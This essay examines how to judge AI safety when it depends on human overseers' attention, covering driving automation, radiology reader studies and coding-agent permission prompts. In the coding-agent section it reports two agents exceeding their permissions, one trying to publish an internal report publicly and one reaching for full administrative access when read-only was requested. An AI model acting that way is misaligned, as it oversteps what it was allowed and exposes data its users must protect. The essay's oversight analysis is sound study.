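# Judging an AI system's safety when it depends on how attentive its human overseers are

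## Why safety can depend on who is supervising

Many AI systems work under an overseer, a person whose job is to catch their mistakes. A car steers itself while its driver watches the road. Software marks suspected disease on a scan, and a radiologist evaluates the mark. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, proposes a command, and a developer approves or refuses it. The makers of these systems expect occasional dangerous errors and rely on the overseer to stop them in time. But how well overseers do this varies from person to person and from day to day. The same software can therefore be safe with one overseer and dangerous with another, so anyone judging its safety has to decide whose supervision to assume.

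Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this oversight as a defence against the risks that remain after technical safeguards. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

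### Three settings

"Level 2" is a rating on the engineering society SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed continuously under certain conditions, typically in free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather (SAE Update, 2022). The driver watches the road and the system. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the seat is driving whenever the features are on, even with feet off the pedals and without steering. The driver must also be ready to take over "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*).

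The hazard a driver has to catch may be as obvious as a stopped car. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), examined two fatal crashes in which Fords running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the last moments before either crash. Three people died, all in other vehicles. In such cases the hazard is often visible for several seconds. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 17% of them, five to ten in 37%, two to five in 39%, and under two in 7%. These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out every hazard that a driver saw and dealt with.

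For radiology, Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives each a probability of bleeding. The clinician has to notice a bleed that the tool passed over, and also to reject a false mark before it leads to needless treatment. A bleed in the brain is urgent, but the image stands still and the reader can look twice. How long the reader actually looks depends a good deal on how much time the hospital allots. (Gaube and colleagues class the reading clinician in this example as a user of the tool, and give the oversight role to a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. For the patient it matters only that somebody corrects the error in time, so both count as overseers here.)

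A coding agent usually waits for an answer, so developers have time to consider each request, but they have many to consider. They make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through permission prompts, the agent's requests for approval before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic describes two harmful attempts from its own offices. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, asked for read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped both, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default in place of most prompts. Under manual approval, a developer in the middle of other work would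 have had to notice them.

Overseers also need to check the code itself, where errors can be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some misread evidence that was in front of them. Even unlimited time is not much help to people who are this confident, because they see no reason to keep checking.

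### A model of the harm

The expected harm from one overseer's use of a system is a product of three quantities:

harm = dangerous errors made by the AI × miss rate × damage per missed error

The miss rate is the share of the dangerous errors that the overseer fails to stop. Harm for the system as a whole is the sum of these products over the overseer population, meaning everyone who supervises the system in use. If dangerous errors arise equally often for everyone and do the same damage on average, the sum simplifies to

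total harm = N × d × (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)

where N is the number of dangerous errors, d the damage from each missed one, m₁ the first overseer's miss rate, and w₁ the share of the system's activity which that overseer supervises. The part in brackets is the average miss rate, weighted by use.

Suppose that people who miss 5% of dangerous errors supervise nine tenths of an AI system's use, and people who miss 80% supervise the rest. Out of 1,000 dangerous errors, 900 occur under the attentive group, which misses 45, and 100 occur under the inattentive group, which misses 80. Together they miss 125, or 12.5%, although the typical overseer misses only 5%. The inattentive group accounts for 64% of the harm. Halving the system's error rate would reduce the missed errors to about 62, while making the inattentive group as attentive as the other would reduce them to 50 without any change to the software.

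The average miss rate has to weight overseers by how much they use the system, because a survey that only counts overseers can't distinguish populations with very different averages. If one overseer in ten is inattentive but uses the system three times as much as each of the others, a quarter of the use is poorly supervised and the average miss rate is nearly 24%. If the inattentive overseer uses it a third as much as each of the others, the average is under 8%.

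Real cases differ from the model. An overseer who catches an error may prevent only part of the harm. NHTSA notes that even when a hazard appears less than two seconds before impact, an attentive driver may reduce the severity of a crash without avoiding it. Errors may also be more common where supervision is worst, for instance if drivers who look away from the road also turn the system on in places it handles badly. In that case, the simple average understates the harm.

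The model also leaves out the cost of objecting too often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of errors that the checker corrects, which is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct statements that the checker wrongly changes. Together they give the checker's sensitivity,

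d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A separate quantity, the criterion, describes how much evidence the checker wants before objecting. A developer who refuses every command has a miss rate of zero and no sensitivity whatever, and gets no work out of the agent.

### Differences between people and lapses within one person

An overseer's 80% miss rate may reflect a lasting trait or a temporary state. Some people oversee poorly on most days because they lack skill or habitually trust the system. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* offers a scale for measuring how prone a person is to such trust, and radiologists who read the same images differ measurably in what they find. But good overseers also perform poorly at times, after too little sleep or late in a long session.

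Total harm is the same whether attention varies between overseers or within each one, but the remedies differ. Suppose everyone in the example is attentive nine tenths of the time and misses 80% in the remaining tenth. The average miss rate is still 12.5%, and the inattentive periods still produce 64% of the harm. If attention varies between people, a maker or employer can in principle find the weak overseers and train or exclude them. If it varies within each person, there is nobody to exclude, and the useful measures are breaks, alerts and limits on session length. A rule about the worst tenth of overseers also gives a different result in each case, because that tenth misses 80% when attention varies between people and 12.5% when it varies within each person.

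Evidence often fails to show whether some supervisors are consistently less attentive than others or all supervisors are inattentive some of the time. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reports from the NTSB's files that the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen seconds before hitting a stationary vehicle at 74 mph. One glance before one crash cannot show whether the driver did this on every trip. Experiments can have the same limitation. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers each meet a single dangerous command during a coding session. Testers who met it early blocked about 17% of these commands, and those who met it after fifty or more prompts blocked about 5%. Attention probably declined during the session, but each tester was tested only once, so the comparison is between different people. Researchers would have to test the same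 people repeatedly to learn whether a few would catch nearly every dangerous command or all of them would catch a small share.

### Why attention declines

Research on how attention declines over time began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, despite being trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Using a simulated radar display known as the Clock Test, he found that accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the US National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline over time in detecting occasional signals the vigilance decrement. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports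 that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which matters for any system whose main safeguard is an instruction to pay attention.

Automation complacency, which often occurs alongside the vigilance decrement, is the decline in a person's checking of a system that has usually been right. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which can set in during any long watch for something rare, complacency requires a machine the person trusts and usually another task to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions.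 For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level, and for others it alternated every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whatever the routine's reliability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

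The 1993 contrast was between steady and changing reliability, so it does not by itself show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine, but other work suggests that they do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, and one in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though they still did worse than people working by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that operators in industrial plants will not monitor automatic controls effectively once these have worked acceptably for a long time. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able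 to take over. However, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that one kind of inattention, mind wandering, was independent of the automation's reliability.

Some of the decline may be sensible. In the detection model, a checker should demand more evidence before objecting when errors are rarer. Take a checker with a d′ of 2, for whom missing an error matters twenty times as much as challenging a correct output. If one output in ten is wrong, the best policy misses about 8% of errors and needlessly challenges 27% of the correct outputs. If one in a thousand is wrong, the best policy misses about 83% of errors, even though the checker's eyesight and diligence are the same. Observers in vigilance experiments seem to adjust in a similar way. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis of 30 published studies in which people at first overestimated how often signals would come, then responded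 less as their estimates improved. After 75 years, researchers still dispute how much of the decline is adjustment and how much is a real loss of sensitivity, or simply not looking.

A higher miss rate therefore does not always mean more harm. In the calculation just given, missed errors fall from about eight per thousand outputs to fewer than one, because the machine's error rate fell by a larger factor than the checker's miss rate rose. In the 5%/80% population, the average miss rate can rise at most eightfold, from 12.5% to 100%, so a machine that makes a tenth as many dangerous errors must do less harm even if everyone stops checking, provided that people use it for the same tasks. Halving the errors would not guarantee this. But use seldom stays the same, because new people start using a system after its release and earlier users get used to it.

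People can accept all of this and still disagree about which miss rate to assume. Under the average standard, a system is safe enough if the total expected harm across all its overseers is low enough, which in the example means assuming a miss rate of 12.5%. Under the tail standard, it must also be safe enough with the least attentive overseers its maker could have foreseen, which means assuming 80%. Those who give human supervision little credit want the system to be close to safe enough on its own, as if the miss rate were near 100%. Others would call the system safe only for overseers who meet set conditions, and would require the maker or operator to enforce them. In the example, this could lower the miss rate to 5% if the enforcement worked.

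## The case for judging by the average over all overseers

The case for the average standard rests on the premise that every injury counts the same. A pedestrian hit by a car is hurt just as badly whether the driver was usually careful or usually looking at a phone. If every injury counts the same, we should judge a system by how many injuries it leads to across everyone who uses it, including poor overseers. Giving extra weight to the worst tenth of overseers can lead us to choose a system with more injuries overall because it has fewer under those overseers.

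The argument also depends on a comparison. People drive, read scans and type commands without AI too, and they make mistakes. A system that leads to some injuries is still worth having if more people would have been hurt without it. In symbols, it passes if

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … < w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

where w is each overseer's share of the use, as before, h is the harm per unit of use with the system, and b is the harm the same person would do in the same work without it.

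Suppose people driving by hand cause 10 injuries per million hours. With the system, attentive drivers cause 4 per million hours and inattentive drivers cause 20, and attentive drivers account for nine tenths of the hours. The average is 5.6, so the system prevents 4.4 injuries per million hours. A regulator who also required the rate for inattentive drivers to stay below 10 would reject the system, and those injuries would still happen. They would be easy to overlook because they would happen in ordinary crashes, which nobody would connect with the regulator's decision.

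The figure of 20 may be misleading, because people who supervise a system badly may also drive badly by hand. If the inattentive group caused 28 injuries per million hours when driving by hand and the others caused 8, the average by hand is still 10, and the system makes both groups safer. A tail standard with a fixed limit of 10 would still reject the system, but one that compared the worst group with its own earlier record would not. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to write the tail standard.

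None of this justifies judging by the typical overseer. In the earlier example, a maker who tested only with typical overseers would measure a miss rate of 5% when the average is 12.5%, and so underestimate the harm by a factor of 2.5. The average includes the worst overseers, so a maker judged by it can't ignore them, and improving their supervision may be the cheapest way to lower the average.

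### The standard in use

Tesla uses this kind of reasoning in seeking European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. In *Article 39*, a safety case supporting requests for exemptions from existing driver-assistance rules, Tesla argues that regulators should not judge the system only by how it carries out manoeuvres. It treats driver monitoring, limits on the system's operation, driver education, on-screen warnings and the driver's ability to take over as parts of one safety design. Tesla argues that this combination is safer than manual driving "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection".

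The logic is sound, but it also implies that a good car whose drivers have stopped watching can be more dangerous than a worse car with attentive drivers. Tesla therefore needs evidence about the car and driver together. Its main evidence is collisions per mile, which it reports to be well below the rate for manually driven Teslas. A per-mile rate has the advantage of automatically weighting drivers by how much they use the system. It is difficult to estimate the other side of the inequality, the harm that the same people would have done on the same trips without the system. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may influence when drivers turn the system on, and that its comparison is observational, not causal.

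The average standard can permit one of the requested exemptions, which would let a Tesla begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even when the driver monitoring system has detected an inattentive driver. In support, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning from that system. Under the average standard, the exemption is justified if the collision rate is low enough with those lane changes included. Judging by the inattentive drivers would instead require the crash rate for those 13 million alone.

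Anthropic took a similar approach to permission prompts. It set out to test whether its automatic check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which meant comparing the check with what developers actually approve, including those who approve by reflex. This is the right baseline for the average standard because the check replaces real developers, not ideal ones. But the baseline is low, and a better-designed prompt might have raised it, in which case the fair comparison would be with that prompt.

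In an experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Each tester counted once, but a developer who runs an agent all day makes many more of these decisions than one who opens it once a week. In the same announcement, Anthropic also describes how "a typical user" deals with prompts, as if that were the same as the average. Neither point is likely to reverse the result when the gap between the check and the testers is so large, but either could if the gap were small. A change that improves the average can also be a loss for someone who reviews every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that developers review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

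### Reader studies of imaging AI

The most developed methods for measuring an average over overseers come from medical imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. For several kinds, including mammogram software, makers must show that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when people follow its instructions. A reader is a clinician who interprets the images. The usual evidence is a reader study, in which several readers each interpret many cases with and without the software. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run one. In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case both ways, with at least four weeks between readings so that nobody remembers the images. The agency wants the readers to be representative of the clinicians who will use the product.

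The result is often a change in the area under the curve, or AUC. Readers rate how likely it is that each patient has the disease. A reader's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Analysts average the AUC over the readers, once with the software and once without, and the difference is the gain.

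How far chance could have moved that gain depends on both the images and the people. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, gives the variance as a sum of seven terms:

var(gain) = σ²₀/N₀ + σ²₁/N₁ + σ²₀₁/(N₀N₁) + σ²ᵣ/Nᵣ + σ²₀ᵣ/(N₀Nᵣ) + σ²₁ᵣ/(N₁Nᵣ) + σ²₀₁ᵣ/(N₀N₁Nᵣ)

Here N₀ is the number of healthy cases, N₁ the number of diseased cases and Nᵣ the number of readers. The first three terms are the case part, which arises because the software helps more on some images than on others and the study includes only a sample of images. The fourth term is the reader part, which arises because the software helps some readers more than others. The last three terms are the interaction between readers and cases. For example, one reader may do especially well with the software on one sort of image, perhaps because of training or the patients that reader has seen before.

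Only adding readers reduces the part of the error that comes from differences between readers. If the gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.03, a study with five readers has a standard error of at least 0.013, even with unlimited images, and can't reliably tell an average gain of 0.02 from no gain. With twenty readers, the minimum standard error falls below 0.007. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, work through a real comparison of two ways of presenting MRI scans of the aorta. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a new study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

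An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the readers as fixed, which removes the reader part and allows a much smaller study. But Hillis and Schartz explain that the conclusion then holds only for the readers who took part. A regulator has to decide about clinicians who were never in the study, so it needs an analysis that treats the readers as a random sample of a larger population. For this, Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more.

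An analysis can treat readers as a random sample even when they are not one. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, or all from the same clinic, may not represent everyone who will use the device. Recruiting readers is hard even for large projects. Gallas describes one whose organisers filled 100 reader places with 42 people, many of whom took part more than once. The average in such a study also gives each reader equal weight, although some clinicians read many times more images than others.

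### How many readers can lose when the average gains

An average gain is compatible with a good many readers doing worse. Suppose the AI raises AUC by 0.02 on average, the standard deviation between readers is 0.03, and the effects follow a normal distribution. Then the share of readers whose accuracy falls is

P(gain < 0) = Φ(−0.02 / 0.03) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve lying below a point. About a quarter of readers are less accurate with the AI than without it. The tenth who do worst lose 0.033 on average, which is more than the average reader gains. A bigger study would make the 0.02 more certain and leave this quarter exactly where it was. The numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme. In an illustration of their own, Hillis and Schartz suppose that the middle 95% of readers have effects between −0.02 and 0.08, which would mean that about 12% do worse.

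The 0.03 has to be the standard deviation of true effects, meaning what each reader would gain on average over a very large number of cases. Observed effects vary more, because each reader sees a limited set of images and doesn't always interpret the same image the same way. If 0.03 were instead the observed standard deviation, and half the observed variance were noise, the true standard deviation would be 0.021 and about 17% of readers would do worse with the AI. Counting the readers whose scores fell during a study will therefore usually overstate how many the AI harms.

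The readers who become less accurate with the software may be strong ones. A very good radiologist distracted by the software might fall from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.91 and still be more accurate than most colleagues. This is less worrying than a poor reader getting worse, but the average gain is the same in both cases. The FDA does ask for results broken down by factors that might change the effect, but its examples are features of patients, abnormalities and equipment, such as lesion size or scanner type, and don't include types of reader.

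### The MASAI trial

Another weakness of reader studies is that readers know they are in a study and that their answers won't change any patient's care. They also usually see far more disease than in ordinary work. Gallas describes a laboratory study that failed to reproduce a result from real screening. A trial with 42,760 women had found digital mammography much better than film for women with dense breasts, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68. In a later controlled study called VIPER, radiologists reread images from 716 of the women, and there was no detectable difference between the two technologies. The radiologists also caught more cancers and raised more false alarms when a larger share of the images contained cancer. Neither technology involved AI, but the same problems apply to any AI product that a maker tests this way.

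The best example of an average measured in real use is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. The radiologists had instructions to turn on these marks only after reading the images.

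Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same people worked under both procedures and the better radiologists could not choose to work with the AI more often.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
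| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms barely changed. Finding more cancers is not a benefit in itself, because screening also picks up some that would never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Interval cancers include some that the readers missed, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that interval cancers are typically more aggressive.

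*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the interval-cancer result in January 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had designed the trial to show that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that test. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes that the 12% fall could be chance.

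Gommers and colleagues found a clearer difference in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found by screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Finding more cancers raises it, even if they are slow ones that would not have surfaced before the next screening, so the increase is weaker evidence of benefit than it first appears. The safest reading is that one radiologist with AI, and two for the riskiest cases, did about as well as two radiologists for everyone, and perhaps better.

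The trial measured the performance of people and software together. Transpara flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. Without their judgment there would have been many more false alarms. The analysis also kept 342 women in the AI group whose images the software failed to process, so the result includes ordinary breakdowns. An evaluation of the software alone would have left out both the radiologists' corrections and the breakdowns.

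The trial is large but has only sixteen overseers. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and eleven read over 5,000 examinations a year. Hernström and colleagues give results by age and type of tumour, but not by radiologist. They calculate their confidence intervals with the women as the sample and do not account for differences between radiologists. In Hillis and Schartz's terms, the conclusion is about women like these when these particular radiologists read their images. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening. The average for their radiologists may be higher or lower than the trial's.

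### Objections about who bears the harm

One objection to the average standard is that it hides who is harmed. In MASAI, some women in the AI group probably had cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, and the higher total number of cancers found doesn't help them. But double reading also harms some women, because radiologists miss cancers that the AI would have marked, and these women are equally hard to identify. A woman about to be screened doesn't know which of these two sets of women she would fall into, so she has good reason to prefer the procedure that misses fewer cancers overall.

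This reply works only while nobody can tell in advance who will lose. If the losses fall mainly on the patients of one hospital, where the readers trust the software too much, those patients can know that they are worse off, and gains elsewhere do little to justify the system to them. A defender of the average standard can respond that it still gives a reason to look for such hospitals, since withdrawing the AI there would raise the average. In the example with the 0.02 gain, if only the quarter of readers who do worse stopped using the AI, the mean gain would rise from 0.020 to about 0.025. But sometimes nobody can identify those readers, and either everyone has to use the system or nobody can. Then the system can meet the average standard despite their patients' losses, because the gains to others are larger, but it may fail the tail standard.

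Bystanders raise a different problem, because they never chose the overseer. A driver who turns on a Level 2 system and looks away has accepted some of the risk and gets the convenience, but people in nearby vehicles haven't agreed to any of the risk. The three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were all in other vehicles.

People outside the car didn't choose the manual drivers around them either. A pedestrian meets drivers roughly in proportion to how much they drive, so their risk is close to the average weighted by use. They therefore have good reason to want a low average, and little reason to care how the danger is divided among the drivers. This is a good answer as long as the average counts only injuries to people outside the car. Suppose that manual driving injures six people inside the car and four outside it per million hours, and that a new system changes this to two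 inside and five outside. Total injuries fall from ten to seven, but people outside the car are in more danger than before.

The objection is met only if the average harm to people outside the car also falls, and checking this requires crash records that show who was hurt. Screening is an easier case, since the same patients bear the risk of a missed cancer and benefit when the AI finds one. Coding agents are more like cars. If a developer saves time by approving an agent's command without reading it, and the command publishes a customer database, the harm falls on the customers.

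## The case for judging by the least attentive overseers who can be foreseen

Supporters of the tail standard argue that a car company knows before it sells anything that some customers will look at their phones while the car steers itself, even if it can't tell which ones. Harm is concentrated among these users. In the earlier example, people who supervise a tenth of the system's use account for 64% of the harm. Much of the harm falls on people outside the car, who have no say in how closely the driver watches the road. The company can address this with one software update that changes how every car responds to a distracted driver, whereas urging drivers to concentrate achieves very little.

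Judging by the least attentive overseers is also more practical. Before release, a maker can measure how well distracted people supervise by giving test drivers a task on a phone, but it is much harder to learn how many customers will be distracted. If the inattentive group turns out to supervise 30% of the use instead of 10%, the average miss rate rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, while the miss rate of the worst tenth stays at 80%. A regulator who approved the system on its average would have relied on a wrong guess about the size of the inattentive group.

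The concentration of harm in the inattentive group doesn't favour either standard, since anyone trying to minimise total harm would also look at that group first. The standards give different answers when it is easier to improve results for the attentive group. Suppose a clearer display helps the attentive group catch every error but does nothing for the others. The average miss rate falls from 12.5% to 8%, eliminating 45 of every 125 missed errors. Under the average standard, that is real progress and may be enough. Supporters of the tail standard reply that the maker is still selling a product that fails eight times in ten with a kind of user it fully expected to have. They believe this knowledge gives the maker a duty to the people those users will hurt, which it cannot fulfil by helping other people.

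Taken literally, though, the least attentive overseer is a driver who has fallen asleep. That driver's miss rate is 100%, so the expected harm is the number of dangerous errors times the damage from each. The standard then tests only whether the car is safe without a driver's attention, which no Level 2 system is meant to be. The literal worst case also depends on how many people use the product. Someone is far more likely to be asleep at the wheel tonight among two million drivers than among two hundred, even if the cars are identical. A usable tail standard must therefore specify how much of the tail counts, or which kinds of inattention count.

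### Measuring the tail

The simplest version ranks overseers by miss rate, weights each by use, and limits the miss rate at a chosen percentile, such as the 90th, which is the level that 90% of use stays at or below. In the example this is 5%, because the attentive group accounts for exactly 90% of use. If the inattentive share grows to 11%, the 90th percentile jumps to 80%. A percentile also doesn't reflect how high miss rates go above it, so a maker whose worst users miss 80% of errors can get the same score as one whose worst users miss all of them.

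Averaging over the whole of the worst share avoids both problems. In finance this measure is known as conditional value at risk, and analysts use it for the mean loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Applied to overseers, it is

T(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α m(u) du

where α is the share of use that counts as the tail, and m(u) is the miss rate at position u when the use is lined up from worst supervised to best. For the 5%/80% population and any α of at least a tenth, the integral comes to (0.1 × 80% + (α − 0.1) × 5%) / α.

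| Share of use counted | Mean miss rate | Under a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 80% | Fails |
| Worst fifth | 42.5% | Fails |
| Worst half | 20% | Just passes |
| All of it | 12.5% | Passes |

The bottom row is the average standard, and the measure approaches the literal worst case as α shrinks to zero. Choosing between the two standards is therefore partly a matter of choosing α, which has no natural value. A regulator who sets α at 0.1 and one who sets it at 0.5 will disagree about this system, though both claim to protect people from the tail.

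The result also depends on whether we rank people or hours of use. If everyone lapses for a tenth of the time, no person stands out, but ranking hours still gives a worst tenth in which overseers miss 80%. A pedestrian has no reason to care whether an inattentive driver is always inattentive, which favours ranking hours. An employer deciding whom to retrain, however, needs to rank people.

A limit on the miss rate alone can also reject the better of two machines. If a new version makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but its worst tenth of overseers miss all of them, up from 80% with the old version, it does an eighth as much damage under those overseers. Yet it could fail a limit that the old version passes. The limit should therefore apply to harm per hour of use, calculated partly from the miss rate.

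The miss rate of the least attentive overseers is also hard to measure, because chance pushes some people to the bottom of any ranking. If all overseers have the same true miss rate of 12.5% and each is tested on eight seeded errors (known errors that a tester plants in the work), the tenth who do worst by chance will miss about 35% of them on average. The system will then fail a 20% limit even though no overseer is less attentive than the others. Testers can avoid this by choosing the worst tenth on one set of errors and measuring them on another, though this makes the test longer.

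A regulator can instead set a limit for each identifiable group, such as radiologists on night shifts. This addresses the concern of patients at a badly run hospital, who can ask about their own hospital's figures. It works only if inattention is concentrated in particular groups. Suppose a fifth of the scans are read at night, and half of the inattentive reading happens then. The night group misses 23.75% and fails the 20% limit, while the day group misses 9.7% and passes. If inattention is spread evenly over day and night, both groups miss 12.5% and pass, although a tenth of the patients still have a reader who misses 80%.

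### Foreseeable misuse in law

Regulators seldom set numbers of this kind. They usually require makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected. The tail standard then becomes a judgement about whether the maker took reasonable steps in the design, given that people will misuse the system in this way.

In a bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) told manufacturers to account for a driver's ease of use and "any foreseeable misuse that may occur". The agency considered software that creates an unreasonable safety risk to be a defect that compels a recall, though it did not expect vehicles that never fail. The trade magazine ISHN reported that, under the bulletin, such a risk could include a partly automated system that does not allow for a distracted driver failing to take back control.

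The EU's AI Act has similar language for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Article 14, on human oversight, covers both kinds of use and adds that overseers must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Neither article contains a percentile or a miss rate. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars have their own approval rules, so of the three settings in this account, the two articles matter most for radiology.

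IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, doesn't require makers to design against "abnormal use". Use counts as abnormal only if it is deliberate and the maker couldn't reasonably do more to control it through the design of the interface. So the maker must still design against a clinician's recklessness if a reasonable change to the screen would prevent the harm.

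Makers then have to show that people can use the device safely, and here the tests are often too small to reveal the tail. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 5% of users belong to some careless group that nobody has identified, the chance that a random sample of 15 includes none of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

or nearly one in two. A tester would need 59 people for a 95% chance of including even one. And if all fifteen participants catch a planted error, a true miss rate as high as 18% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

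These tests do have another purpose, which is to find flaws that the designer can fix. A label that confuses 30% of users has a more than 99% chance of confusing at least one of fifteen participants. The FDA's advice to sample each group separately also helps when the maker can name the groups, such as nurses and patients. But a recruiter cannot ask for people who will stop checking, and some of them may become careless only after weeks of use, which researchers have tried to capture with month-long studies of drivers.

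### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's long inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot is the fullest example of a regulator applying the concept of foreseeable misuse to human oversight. The agency had closed an earlier investigation without identifying a defect trend, noting that Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel and that drivers who ignored its alerts could lose the feature for the rest of the drive. The main change after that was in the number of crashes.

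NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three categories. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road where traction was low, such as on wet surfaces. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering.

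The frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. Investigators could reconstruct what the driver did before impact in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

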